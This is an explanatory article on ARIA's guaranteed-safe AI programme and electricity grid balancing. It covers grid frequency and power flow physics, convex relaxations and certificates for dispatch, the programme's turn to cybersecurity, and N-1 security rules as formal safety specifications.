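# Electricity grid balancing as a first target for guaranteed-safe AI

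## How a grid is balanced, and why it was proposed as a first use of guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to safety in which an AI system may take an action only when a proof shows that the action meets a written safety specification. The proof holds relative to a stated mathematical model of the world, and a separate procedure checks it. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, began a £59 million programme to develop the approach, with electricity grid balancing among the first uses it had in mind. The physics of a grid is well understood, engineers have already expressed many of its safety limits as numbers, and grid operators already use optimization software to make many of their decisions. ARIA has since turned to cybersecurity first, for reasons that have little to do with electricity.

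### Keeping supply equal to demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so the electricity that homes and factories use must be supplied at the same moment by power stations, wind and solar farms, batteries or cables to neighbouring countries. The system operator keeps supply and demand equal. In Great Britain, this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

The main gauge of a grid's balance is frequency. Grids run on alternating current, which flows back and forth 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators in conventional power stations turn in step with the current. When demand exceeds supply, the generators' kinetic energy makes up the shortfall, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. All the machines on one connected grid turn together, so the frequency is nearly the same in Cornwall and in the north of Scotland,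 and control-room staff can read the balance of the whole system from a single number.

Suppose a power station supplying 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor, fails without warning. Consumers notice nothing at first, because every other spinning machine on the grid gives up a little of its energy and slows. Engineers call this stored energy inertia. It gives batteries and generators with automatic controls a few seconds to detect the falling frequency and raise their output. Over the following minutes, staff bring in slower generators to return the frequency to 50 hertz and free the fast reserves for the next failure. If the frequency drops too far, relays cut off blocks of consumers to keep the rest of the grid running. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and do not normally supply inertia, so as they replace conventional power stations,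 the frequency falls faster after a failure.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing net work. Reactive power does not travel well over long lines, so the equipment that supplies or absorbs it has to be near the place that needs it. A grid can therefore have a dangerous voltage in one area even when its frequency is perfect. Lines also overheat and sag when they carry too much current, so it matters where power enters the grid as well as how much.

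The transmission network carries power across the country on high-voltage lines, at 400,000 and 275,000 volts in most of Great Britain, and the system operator measures it closely. Distribution networks carry the power from there to streets and buildings at lower voltages. Engineers built these networks for flow in one direction and put few instruments on them, and a growing number of rooftop solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps now connect to them.

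Some decisions about the grid, such as which lines to build, are made years ahead, while others are made in fractions of a second. On the day before delivery, forecasters estimate demand, wind and sunshine, and generating companies or the operator decide which power stations will run, since a large plant may need hours to start. Engineers call this unit commitment. In Great Britain, companies can keep trading until an hour before each half-hour of delivery. NESO then instructs individual generators, batteries and large consumers to produce or use more or less than they had planned, and pays them to do so. This is called dispatch. People are too slow to make adjustments needed in less than about a minute, so automatic controls make them.

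Wind and solar power have made the earlier stages harder. The Alan Turing Institute's *Short-term forecasting in low-carbon energy systems* describes how dependence on weather widens the range of possible outcomes and leaves operators uncertain until closer to real time. A weather front that arrives an hour late changes wind output, solar output, demand and the flows on many lines at once.

### World model, specification and verifier

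*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, lays out the general approach and divides it into three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the outside world. For a grid, it would be the equations for calculating line flows, voltages and frequency from generator outputs and consumer demand, with ranges for values that forecasters don't know exactly.

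The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. For a grid, it might require every voltage to stay within its allowed range, every line to stay below its rating and the frequency to stay above a minimum, even after the sudden loss of a large generator.

The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof that others can audit. For a grid, it would take a proposed dispatch for the next half-hour and either return such a proof or reject the dispatch.

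Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, gave the typical form of the statements to prove. If some condition A holds of the system's state x at time t₀, then the probability that a condition B holds at a later time t₁ lies within a stated range:

A(x(t₀)) ⇒ p₁ ≤ Pr[B(x(t₁))] ≤ p₂

On a grid, A could be "the frequency is between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz", B "the frequency is below 49 hertz one minute later", and p₂ a very small probability that society has agreed to accept. The thesis also gives another type of specification, which caps the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This suits a grid badly because the grid fails if a dispatcher does nothing for long. Almost any harm would therefore have happened without the AI, and the cap would rule out very little. A better baseline is what the present control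 room would have done.

Proofs of this kind are hard to find but, with luck, easy to check, and Dalrymple's plan depends on that difference. A powerful, untrusted AI can search for a certificate, which is a mathematical object containing enough information for a short, simple program to confirm the result. People then need to trust only the checking program. The strongest guarantees Dalrymple wanted were sound upper bounds on the probability of breaking the specification. He was also willing to fund weaker methods, including estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit, provided that they came with an adversarial search for the worst case.

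### ARIA's plan and the place of grids in it

Dalrymple, then the programme's director, objected to how developers test AI models. They put a finite set of questions to a model, or ask skilled users to provoke unsafe answers. This can reveal faults, but it shows little about situations they did not try. He proposed instead a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI models help experts to write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller simple enough to verify. If verification of the main controller fails, a more cautious backup takes over, which is less efficient but has a stronger guarantee. For a grid, the methods operators use today are an obvious candidate for the backup.

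Dalrymple hoped the applications would help persuade governments and AI companies that they could agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement becomes rational if the necessary research takes under 15 years and guaranteed systems yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A working demonstration in one narrow field would be evidence on both points. He listed electricity grids first among four examples; the others were supply chains, clinical trials and the management of 5G radio channels.

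ARIA offered funding for the idea in August 2024. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists seven criteria for an early application. The right-hand column below shows how a grid compares with each.

| ARIA's criterion | What it requires | How a grid compares |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Scalability | A family of problems from simple to complex | Test networks run from a few nodes to many thousands |
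| (b) Known in principle | No unsolved science, and sufficiently detailed measurements | Circuit laws are settled; measurements are good on transmission and sparse on distribution |
| (c) Predictable in principle | Small differences at the start must not swamp the outcome | Demand follows daily and weekly habits; wind and solar output follow the weather |
| (d) Need for high trust | Unreliability is what now keeps AI out | A wrong dispatch can black out a region |
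| (e) Absence of bias | Unbiased data, or a plan to deal with the bias | Physical measurements raise the issue less than social data do |
| (f) Large-scale relevance | Total value in the billions of pounds | Great Britain spends billions of pounds a year on balancing |
| (g) Existing baseline | A present method to compare with | Control-room practice and its records |

Few fields meet the criteria as well as grid balancing does. The second and third criteria are doubtful because the physics of the grid meets them easily, but the data and the weather do not.

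ARIA listed five energy tasks. The first was real-time dispatch, which it thought was especially complex with storage and more renewable supply. The second was monitoring and stabilising grid phase, which is the timing of the alternating-current wave at different points. If the timing in two regions drifts too far apart, the regions disconnect from each other. The other three tasks were making probabilistic forecasts of demand, keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels, and planning new transmission capacity.

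These are very different jobs for a verifier. Dispatch and phase control act on the grid directly and leave minutes or less for a check. A forecast does not directly affect the grid, so the verifier has to establish whether its stated probabilities match what happens. Planning allows months for a proof, but the proof has to account for decades of uncertainty. Keeping network models current maintains the world model that all the other proofs depend on. By listing this task, ARIA acknowledged that grid models go out of date.

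ARIA first offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to spend 12 to 15 months finding out what customers need, gathering data and simulators, and writing graded test problems and specifications by hand. It then expected to give two to four teams a further £8.4 million (£8.2 million elsewhere in the call) to build a proof of concept and then a product. The "stretch goal" was for an operator in a suitable field to be using such a system in real operations by 2028. ARIA excluded verified software because it thought that the AI community already regarded that application as possible and valuable, and that a physical system would change more minds.

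### The argument from blackouts

In June 2025, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) made the case for grids to a wider public. It opened with two recent events: the ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal that April, in which at least eight people died, and a substation fire that closed Heathrow airport for a day and led to more than 1,300 flight cancellations.

Dalrymple's main point about present practice was that operators are cautious because they lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. They keep some power stations running below capacity to cover a sudden shortfall, which is called spinning reserve, and they often keep coal or gas plants on the system when renewable energy is plentiful. He put Britain's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. AI could run the system closer to its true limits, but no operator should let it do so just because it passed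 tests. Tests may miss a particular combination of events, such as a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Fixing the AI after a failed test can also cause harm. For example, a rule that forbids shutting down a power station when demand is high might also block an emergency shutdown.

In the remedy he described, grid experts, with help from AI, first turn requirements such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power into equations. The AI system then produces a proof that its actions keep those quantities within bounds under all the conditions in the model. The operator deploys the system only after a separate program has checked the proof. For as long as the system is in use, a runtime monitor compares the real grid with the proof's assumptions.

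The two disasters support the proposal less well than the economics does. Dalrymple wrote before investigators had reported on the Iberian blackout, and he repeated an early suspicion about fluctuating renewable output. Investigators later traced the collapse to voltages that rose too high, but his sample rule guards only against voltages that are too low. For Heathrow, he had in mind an AI that would monitor transformers for decaying oil and worn insulation, which is a useful diagnostic tool, but a proof about dispatch would not have prevented the fire. On the economics, a verifier that showed how much margin the grid really has could let operators hold less reserve without taking more risk, though Dalrymple did not estimate how much of the £3 billion this would save.

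### The case as seven premises

Taken together, the thesis, the call and the article amount to an argument with seven premises.

1. The physics is known and computable. The laws of circuits and rotating machines give the flows, voltages and frequency that follow from a dispatch, and computers can solve the equations for a network of national size.

2. Engineers can write safety down. Operators already work to numerical limits, and to rules about which failures the grid must survive. The premise also requires that a grid which meets those limits is in fact safe.

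3. Forecast uncertainty has usable bounds. A proof about the next half-hour or the next day has to cover every plausible level of wind, sunshine and demand, so somebody has to state what is plausible, either as a range or as a probability.

4. A verifier can check actions in time. A day-ahead schedule leaves hours for the check, dispatch leaves minutes, and a response to a failed generator leaves less than a second unless engineers have proved the controller safe beforehand.

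5. The model matches the real grid. Its list of lines, its equipment settings and its measurements have to be right, or wrong by no more than the proof allows for.

6. There is value beyond present methods. Operators already use optimization software with safety limits built in, and a guaranteed-safe system has to save money or prevent failures compared with that.

7. Operators and regulators would accept it. In the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system*, officials are still asking what keeps beneficial AI out of the energy system and where regulation needs to be clearer.

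ARIA's criteria do not include the second and fourth of these, written limits and timely checks. Both follow from the gatekeeper design, because a gatekeeper needs a specification to check against and a control room cannot use an answer that comes late.

Automatic real-time dispatch needs all seven premises, but some applications need fewer. A planner choosing a power line for 2040 can wait a week for a proof, for example, and software that advises control-room staff requires less from a regulator than software that sends instructions itself.

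Proving that a dispatch is safe over a wider range of weather makes it safer but requires more reserve, which reduces the savings. A proof that covered all conceivable weather might require more spinning reserve than operators keep today. The savings Dalrymple had in mind appear only if careful bounds turn out narrower than the margins operators now hold based on experience, which is an empirical question for each grid.

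No proof can establish the premise that the model matches the grid, because the proof starts from the model. Evidence for the match has to come from measurements, records of past disturbances and the runtime monitor, which may detect a mismatch only after the grid has begun to behave abnormally.

### The turn to cybersecurity

Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The energy projects were SAINTES, at the University of Exeter, and SAGEflex, at Oxford, which was about coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Both were at the groundwork stage, with product development to follow.

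In November 2025 the programme changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to award £18 million to a single organization to train specialized AI for the gatekeeper. He now expected general models to gain many of the same abilities anyway, and ARIA stopped the selection and chose to widen its toolkit for writing models and checking proofs instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, software with a proof that it lets through only permitted traffic. Power grids were now discussed as customers for the firewall, because control connections that once had their own wires often run over the internet.

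ARIA cancelled the second phase for physical applications after the interview, in a 2026 notice on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end, considered extensions for a few of them and dropped the planned call. It explained that the applications had been meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk models from the public, but they had not done so. ARIA judged the need for guaranteed tools most urgent in cybersecurity, and it has since put £22 million into eight projects there, more than twice what it had planned for the second phase.

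Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. The change was partly political. In *Safeguarded AI*, she wrote that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient instead. Verified software, which ARIA had excluded in 2024 because people already believed in it, became the starting point. Ammann argued that the effort needed for proofs had always scaled badly with the size of the system, and that AI could now change this.

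None of these reasons concerns a grid, and ARIA did not report that the physics was too hard, that the checks were too slow or that operators had refused. The change is therefore weak evidence for or against the seven premises, though it removed the most direct way of testing them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, before the date of the original stretch goal, and Ammann left open whether there would be another call for applications in 2027.

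Her later examples still include energy, but in a slightly different role. She placed dispatch, forecasting, grid modelling and transmission planning under decision support and optimization, and no longer mentioned stabilising grid phase. She described two designs for physical systems in general. One is a planning tool whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees. The other is an automatic system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a proof that covers all three together.

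ARIA's two theses give consistent estimates of the potential benefit. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a field where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds, a total over all future years. In 2026 Ammann wrote of benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, with grid balancing as an example. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £200 million a year for twenty years is worth about £2.8 billion today. Dalrymple had also used the annual figure in his own list of criteria. A saving of £200 million a year would be about 7 per cent of the £3 billion annual cost of balancing.

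## Power flow equations and what their simplifications can prove

The claim that the physics is known and computable looks like the safest of the seven premises. The power flow equations give the voltages and line flows that result from a dispatch. However, scheduling and market software mostly uses simplified versions of these equations, and a proof about a simplified grid does not always hold for the real one. That depends on whether the simplified model allows more states than the real grid, fewer, or different ones.

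### The equations at a node

Engineers treat a grid as a set of nodes, or buses, joined by lines and transformers. The voltage at node i is a wave with a magnitude Vᵢ and a phase angle θᵢ, the amount by which the wave leads the one at a chosen reference node. When the grid runs steadily, two equations hold at every node, here in the form that Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets*, use:

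Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ (Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ (Gᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ − Bᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ)

Pᵢ is the real power entering the network at node i (generation minus demand), and Qᵢ is the reactive power entering there. θᵢₖ is the angle difference θᵢ − θₖ. The sum runs over node i and every node k that shares a line with it. For a line between i and k with resistance r, which turns power into heat, and reactance x, which opposes alternating current without consuming power, Gᵢₖ = −r/(r² + x²) and Bᵢₖ = x/(r² + x²). Gᵢᵢ is minus the sum of Gᵢₖ over all the lines that meet at node i, and Bᵢᵢ is minus the sum of Bᵢₖ, each with a correction for any equipment connected between the node and the ground.

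Each node has four quantities: real power (P), reactive power (Q), voltage magnitude (V) and voltage angle. Two are set in advance, and the equations give the other two. Demand sets P and Q at a town, while at a power station the operator sets P and the station's controls hold V. One station, at the "slack" node, has no set output in the calculation and makes up whatever the lines lose as heat.

### The linear approximation

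Four assumptions reduce these equations to a linear model. Engineers call it the DC model because it has the same form as the equations of a direct-current circuit, although the grid runs on alternating current.

One simplification assumes that a line's resistance r is tiny compared with its reactance x. G then disappears and B becomes 1/x, so the model has no line losses. This assumption is reasonable at high voltage but poor on local networks, where cables have relatively more resistance. *Lossy DC Power Flow* (2016) cites earlier tests in which the errors became significant once r reached a quarter of x.

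The model assumes that voltages are near nominal, so every V is set to 1, in units of the nominal voltage, and the real-power equation reduces to a sum of terms sin θᵢₖ / xᵢₖ. The assumption depends on equipment that holds voltages steady. Most nodes on distribution networks and many on transmission networks lack such equipment, as the lecture notes *DC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) point out. The notes recommend the model for lightly loaded systems and for a first idea of the flows in other systems.

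The DC model assumes that angle differences are small, so that sin θ is close to θ in radians. The error is about half a per cent at 10 degrees and nearly 5 per cent at 30. Angle differences grow on long, heavily loaded lines and on damaged grids. *Resilient Transmission Grid Design* (2017) tested grid upgrades planned with the DC model against severe damage. Even with tight limits on the angles, the upgrades left up to 3.7 per cent of critical demand and 6.7 per cent of other demand unserved.

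The simplified model treats reactive power as negligible, so the second equation drops out. Voltage no longer appears in the model, so no proof in it can rule out a voltage that is too high or too low. For example, the model cannot represent the rising voltages behind the Iberian blackout.

What remains is one linear equation per node:

Pᵢ = Σₖ (θᵢ − θₖ) / xᵢₖ

Most electricity markets use the DC model because computers can solve very large linear systems quickly and reliably. In *DC Power Flow Revisited*, Stott, Jardim and Alsaç (2009) wrote that the model has compelling advantages when its flows are reasonably correct, but warned that this accuracy is "by no means assured".

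### Three nodes and a line limit

Take three nodes joined in a triangle by identical lines of reactance x. A power station at node 1 sends 150 MW to a town at node 3. The power can flow directly or by way of node 2. Both paths span the same angle difference, but the indirect path has twice the reactance and so carries half as much:

direct flow = (θ₁ − θ₃)/x = 100 MW

indirect flow = (θ₁ − θ₃)/2x = 50 MW

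Suppose the direct line can carry at most 80 MW. The operator cannot steer power onto the indirect path, but can change where power enters the network. Node 2 also has a power station. Of each megawatt it sends to the town, two-thirds flows along the line from 2 to 3 and one-third flows through node 1. Moving a megawatt of production from node 1 to node 2 therefore reduces the flow on the direct line by only a third of a megawatt, so the operator must move 60 MW to remove the 20 MW excess. Node 1 then produces 90 MW and node 2 produces 60 MW. The flows are 80 MW on the direct line, 10 MW from 1 to 2 and 70 MW from 2 to 3.

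If the town also has a small generator, and a megawatt-hour costs £50 at node 1, £80 at node 2 and £100 in the town, using node 2 raises the total cost by £1,800 an hour. A megawatt produced in the town relieves the direct line by two-thirds of a megawatt, so 30 MW there is enough, at an extra cost of £1,500 an hour. The town's location therefore makes its generator the cheaper option overall, even though it has the highest price per megawatt-hour.

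Optimal power flow extends this calculation to a whole network by finding the cheapest dispatch that satisfies the power flow equations and the limits on generators, voltages and lines. With the DC equations, the answer above (120 MW from node 1 and 30 MW in the town) is provably the cheapest dispatch within the limit.

The same dispatch breaks the limit under the AC equations, so the proof's world model was wrong, even though the proof itself contained no mistake. If each line has a resistance of 0.02 and a reactance of 0.1 per unit, on a base of 100 megavolt-amperes, and all three voltages are held at nominal, the lines lose about 2 MW. Node 1 then has to produce 122 MW, of which 81.3 MW enters the direct line. A line's heating depends on its total current, including the part due to reactive power. With reactive power included, the direct line carries 82.3 megavolt-amperes, nearly 3 per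 cent over its limit.

The missing 2 MW is an example of a general result. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, proved that no dispatch from the standard DC problem satisfies the AC equations, because generation equals demand in the DC model but must exceed demand by the losses on a real grid. She assumed that each demand is a fixed amount of real and reactive power, that power flows on at least one line, that the admittance matrix (the table of G and B values) is symmetric, and that all resistances and reactances are positive.

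Baker also argued that correcting for losses does not help. The voltages and angles in the corrected DC solution do still fail the AC equations, but the generator outputs may be deliverable, because the real grid can settle at other voltages. Her proof about the correction also treats every G as positive, although G is negative for an ordinary line, so her argument from losses is more reliable.

Operators know about the mismatch and adjust DC dispatches until an AC calculation shows that they are feasible. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimates the cost of such repairs by taking DC solutions for a public library of test grids and finding the fewest generators whose output had to change. On average, these generators made up 15.6 per cent of total capacity, and the repaired dispatch cost 1.10 per cent more than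 one optimized on the AC equations from the start. Voltages and reactive power could adjust freely in the study, so the repairs that operators make in practice probably cost more. Optimizing on the AC equations would save that money without any AI or formal proof. If operators adopted it, a guaranteed-safe system would have to beat a higher baseline.

### Why the AC problem is hard

With the AC equations, optimal power flow is no longer convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a convex problem, an optimizer can reach the best point by steadily reducing the cost. The states that satisfy the AC equations form a curved and sometimes disconnected set, so an optimizer can stop at a dispatch that is cheaper than nearby ones but not the cheapest overall. Its failure to find any dispatch also does not prove that none exists.

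Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, whatever the software. Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014), in *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard*, showed that even deciding whether any dispatch can meet a given demand is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. They put one load at the centre of a star, with a generator at the end of each line, and made the strength of each line proportional to a whole number from a list. They set the load's real and reactive demand in a ratio that a line can deliver only at its limit. Every line must therefore be either full or idle, so meeting the demand means choosing numbers from the list that add up exactly to a target. This is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The proof assumes that all voltages are fixed and that the lines have limits,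 but it applies even to networks without loops, the simplest kind.

For networks with loops, Bienstock and Verma (2015) proved a stronger result in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility*. Their problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are short, and even when the lines lose no power. The proof uses a five-node network that can carry only less than 0.16 units of power or between about 0.77 and 0.89. This network works as a switch, and enough of these switches connected together can encode a logic puzzle.

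Both results concern the worst case, and ordinary grids are much easier to solve. Johnson and Shin cite a run in which a graphics processor solved an AC problem with 78,484 nodes in about 16 seconds, compared with 390 seconds on a conventional processor. Great Britain's half-hourly dispatch leaves ample time for that. Verifying a dispatch is also easier than optimizing one, because the verifier only has to put the given dispatch and voltages into the equations and check that they balance. The remaining difficulty is rounding. Bienstock and Verma could not show that every solvable case has a short, checkable solution, because the exact values may be irrational and so impossible to write out in full. They conjectured that such a solution exists if the check tolerates a small error.

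### Relaxations: allowing too much

A convex relaxation replaces the nonconvex set of states the grid can be in with a larger convex set that contains all of them, along with some that are physically impossible. *Convex Relaxations in Power System Optimization* (Coffrin and Roald, 2018) is a short guide to the idea and its uses.

The second-order cone relaxation begins by renaming the products in the power flow equations:

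wᵢ = Vᵢ², cᵢₖ = VᵢVₖ cos θᵢₖ, sᵢₖ = VᵢVₖ sin θᵢₖ

The equations for P and Q are linear in these variables. The remaining difficulties are the condition cᵢₖ² + sᵢₖ² = wᵢwₖ and the requirement that the angle differences around any loop add up to zero. *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening* (An, Crozier and Dey, 2026) describes how the relaxation changes the equals sign to ≤ and drops the angle requirement. The equation describes the surface of a cone, and the inequality also includes the cone's interior.

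The semidefinite relaxation instead collects the products of all pairs of node voltages in one large matrix. An actual grid state gives a matrix of rank one, in which a single list of voltages generates every entry. The relaxation drops the rank requirement and keeps a weaker, convex one called positive semidefiniteness. This relaxation is often the tightest of the three and usually the slowest. The quadratic convex relaxation keeps the voltages and angles as variables and encloses each sine, cosine and product in a convex envelope.

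If even the enlarged set contains no state that meets the demand and the limits, the real grid has none either. This proves that the problem is infeasible, which an AC solver cannot do by failing to find an answer. Molzahn, Dawar and colleagues (2013) used a semidefinite relaxation to show that particular power flow equations, including the limits on generators' reactive power, have no solution. With such a proof, control room staff would know to change the plan, for example by starting another power station, instead of searching longer.

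A relaxation also puts an upper limit on how much money a better dispatch could save. Its cheapest state costs no more than the cheapest real one, so the most that can be saved on a known dispatch is the difference between its cost and the relaxation's lowest cost. In *Advanced Cutting-Plane Algorithms for ACOPF*, Bienstock and Villagra (2025) approximated the semidefinite relaxation with linear constraints and ran it on an Apple M2 Pro machine with 16 GB of memory. The table gives results after they randomly changed every load by about 1 per cent and reused constraints from an earlier run.

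| Nodes in the test grid | Gap to the best known AC dispatch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9,241 | 1.8% | 308 s |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 7 s |
| 13,659 | 1.6% | 429 s |
| 25,000 | 0.4% | 32 s |
| 78,484 | 0.9% | 124 s |

The linear form makes bounds easier to verify. Bienstock and Villagra warn that solvers working directly on the semidefinite problem have returned invalid bounds. Solving a linear program produces a weight for each constraint, and adding up the weighted constraints reproduces the bound. The weights serve as a certificate because a short program can correct them for rounding and then do the addition in exact arithmetic. For grid operators who solve the same kind of problem many times a day, An and colleagues moved most of the work offline by computing constraints once for a whole range of demands and reusing them. This made later runs about 272 times faster and widened the average gap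 only from 3.80 to 4.32 per cent. The constraints remain valid as long as the set of lines is unchanged and demand stays in the range.

Neither kind of proof shows that a particular dispatch is safe, because the cheapest state in the enlarged set may be impossible. Johnson and Shin also applied their repair method to relaxations. The repair had to change generators making up 17.2 per cent of capacity for the second-order cone relaxation and 16.9 per cent for the quadratic convex one, slightly more than for the DC model. The dispatches were unusable before repair, but afterwards they cost 0.68 and 0.78 per cent more than the AC optimum, which was less than the repaired DC dispatches cost.

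A relaxation is exact when its solution is also a real state of the grid. For the semidefinite relaxation, this happens when the solution matrix has rank one. For networks without loops, *Exact Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks* gives a condition that engineers can check in advance. If it holds, the second-order cone relaxation finds the true optimum after they tighten the limits slightly. The condition holds for four standard test networks and two real ones. *Distributed Convex Second-Order Optimization for AC/DC Hybrid Distribution Systems* (2026) reports practically the same cost from the relaxed and exact models on three local networks. On the largest, the relaxed model took 4 seconds and the exact one took 21. On transmission grids, which have many loops, the second-order cone relaxation is typically not exact, according to *A Bezier Curve Based Approach to the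 Convexification* (2025).

The semidefinite relaxation can fail even on a network with two nodes and one generator. *Inexactness of SDP Relaxation and Valid Inequalities for Optimal Power Flow* (Kocuk, Dey and Sun, 2014) examines such a network in which the generator has a minimum output, as most real power stations do. Depending on the parameter values, the relaxation was exact, gave too low a cost, or had a solution when the real problem had none. This is partly because the interior of the filled-in cone contains states in which a line loses more power than physics allows for the flow it carries. If a generator cannot turn down far enough, these fictitious losses can absorb the surplus in the relaxed model. A verifier that accepted any dispatch with a relaxed solution would then approve a physically impossible one.

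### Proving that a given dispatch is safe

The most direct proof is a solved AC power flow with a guaranteed bound on its error. Most software solves the equations by Newton's method, which makes a guess, treats the equations as linear near that guess, solves them, and repeats. It stops when the equations nearly balance, which does not guarantee that an exact solution is nearby. The difference can matter in practice. When Johnson and Shin solved the AC problem to a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million, generators with 6.1 per cent of capacity still had to change. The recent gains in speed come mainly at the looser tolerance. Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues (2025) found in *ExaModelsPower.jl* that graphics processors were up to a hundred times faster on large problems at tolerances down to one in 10,000, but results were mixed at tighter tolerances.

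Kantorovich's theorem, which *Hybrid Methods in Solving Alternating-Current Optimal Power Flows* (2015) applies to this problem, can prove that an exact solution exists near the computed answer. Let b be the size of the next Newton step from the computed answer, and let L measure how fast the equations' slopes change nearby. If 2bL ≤ 1 and the equations are well behaved in the surrounding region, an exact solution lies within 2b of the computed answer. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020) describes Krawczyk's 1969 test, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and can show that a small box contains exactly one solution. The verifier then checks that every state in the box is within the limits. The same checks apply whether the dispatch came from an optimizer or from a neural network that imitates one.

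Such a proof covers one dispatch at one level of demand, and demand will change before the half-hour is over. A convex restriction covers a region, which is a convex set inside the set of safe dispatches. Every dispatch in the region is therefore safe, although some safe dispatches fall outside it.

Lee and colleagues build a convex set of safe dispatches around the grid's present operating point. They rearrange the AC equations into the form x = F(x, u), where u is the dispatch and x the resulting voltages and angles. They then look for a box-like region of states, all within the limits, that F maps into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function of this kind maps at least one point in the region to itself. That point satisfies x = F(x, u), so it solves the AC equations, and it is within the limits because the whole region is. The conditions on u are convex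 quadratic inequalities whose number grows in proportion to the grid's size. *Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction* (2019) added limits on line flows.

The same idea can justify limited use of the DC model. *Synchronized states of power grids and oscillator networks by convex optimization* (2024) proves an upper bound on the difference between linear and nonlinear real-power flows. If a line's DC flow plus that bound is below the line's limit, its flow in the nonlinear model is also within the limit, but that model still ignores losses and changes in voltage.

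Restrictions are useful in practice only if the safe regions are large enough, and so far the regions are small. Zhu (2026), in *Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics*, computed them for standard test grids of 39 and 118 nodes, allowing each demand to differ from its forecast by 0.5 per cent. With normal demand, all the generators could move at once by up to 0.57 per cent of their capacity on the smaller grid and 0.32 per cent on the larger. With demand 10 per cent lower, these limits rose to 1.18 and 0.44 per cent. Movements in a favourable direction could be larger. Even so, Zhu's software had to change the dispatches produced by ordinary DC optimization by an average of 136 MW and 104 MW on the two grids (the square root of the summed squares over all generators). The movements it carried out averaged about 20 MW.

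All the dispatches it accepted on these two grids satisfied the AC limits, and a decision typically took less than 10 milliseconds. On an artificial grid of 3,200 nodes, preparing the certificate took about four minutes and each decision about two seconds. To get a certificate for this grid, Zhu had to shrink the permitted error in demand to 0.0025 per cent, far smaller than the error in any real forecast. In half of the 120 trials on this grid, the dispatch also failed a separate check on whether the balancing generator could change its output fast enough.

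Restrictions are therefore fast enough to use, but each covers only a narrow range of dispatches. An operator who used one today would have a sound proof, but its range would be too narrow to follow the evening rise in demand unless the software kept building new regions as grid conditions changed. Each certificate also assumes a fixed set of lines and running generators, so another certificate is needed for the sudden loss of a line, which the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive.

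## N-1 and other security rules as safety specifications

The N-1 rule used by grid operators is good evidence that engineers can write down what safety means. It requires a grid with N elements in service to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any one of them. The rule is easy to express mathematically, but it is harder to decide which losses to include and what an operator may assume about the rest of the grid when one happens.

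### N-1 as a formal sentence

Let u be the dispatch and C the list of contingencies, including the case in which nothing fails. The dispatch u is N-1 secure if, for every c in C:

flow on line ℓ after c ≤ rating of ℓ, for every line and transformer still in service

Vmin ≤ voltage at node i after c ≤ Vmax, for every node i

fmin ≤ frequency at time t after c ≤ fmax, for every moment t

The flow and voltage limits apply to the state the grid settles into after a loss, so a verifier can check them by deleting the lost element from the power flow equations and solving again. The frequency limit applies from the moment of the loss onward, so checking it also requires equations of motion.

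This is the preventive form of the rule, in which the dispatch must already be safe for every loss with only automatic controls to help. The corrective form also lets the operator act after a loss. For every c, there must be an action r that staff can complete in time, with the grid within short-term limits before r and within continuous limits after it. Keith Bell, a power engineer at the University of Strathclyde, gives an example in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), a study for the energy regulator Ofgem. A line may carry more than its continuous rating if the flow is within its 20-minute rating and the operator can reduce it before the 20 minutes are up.

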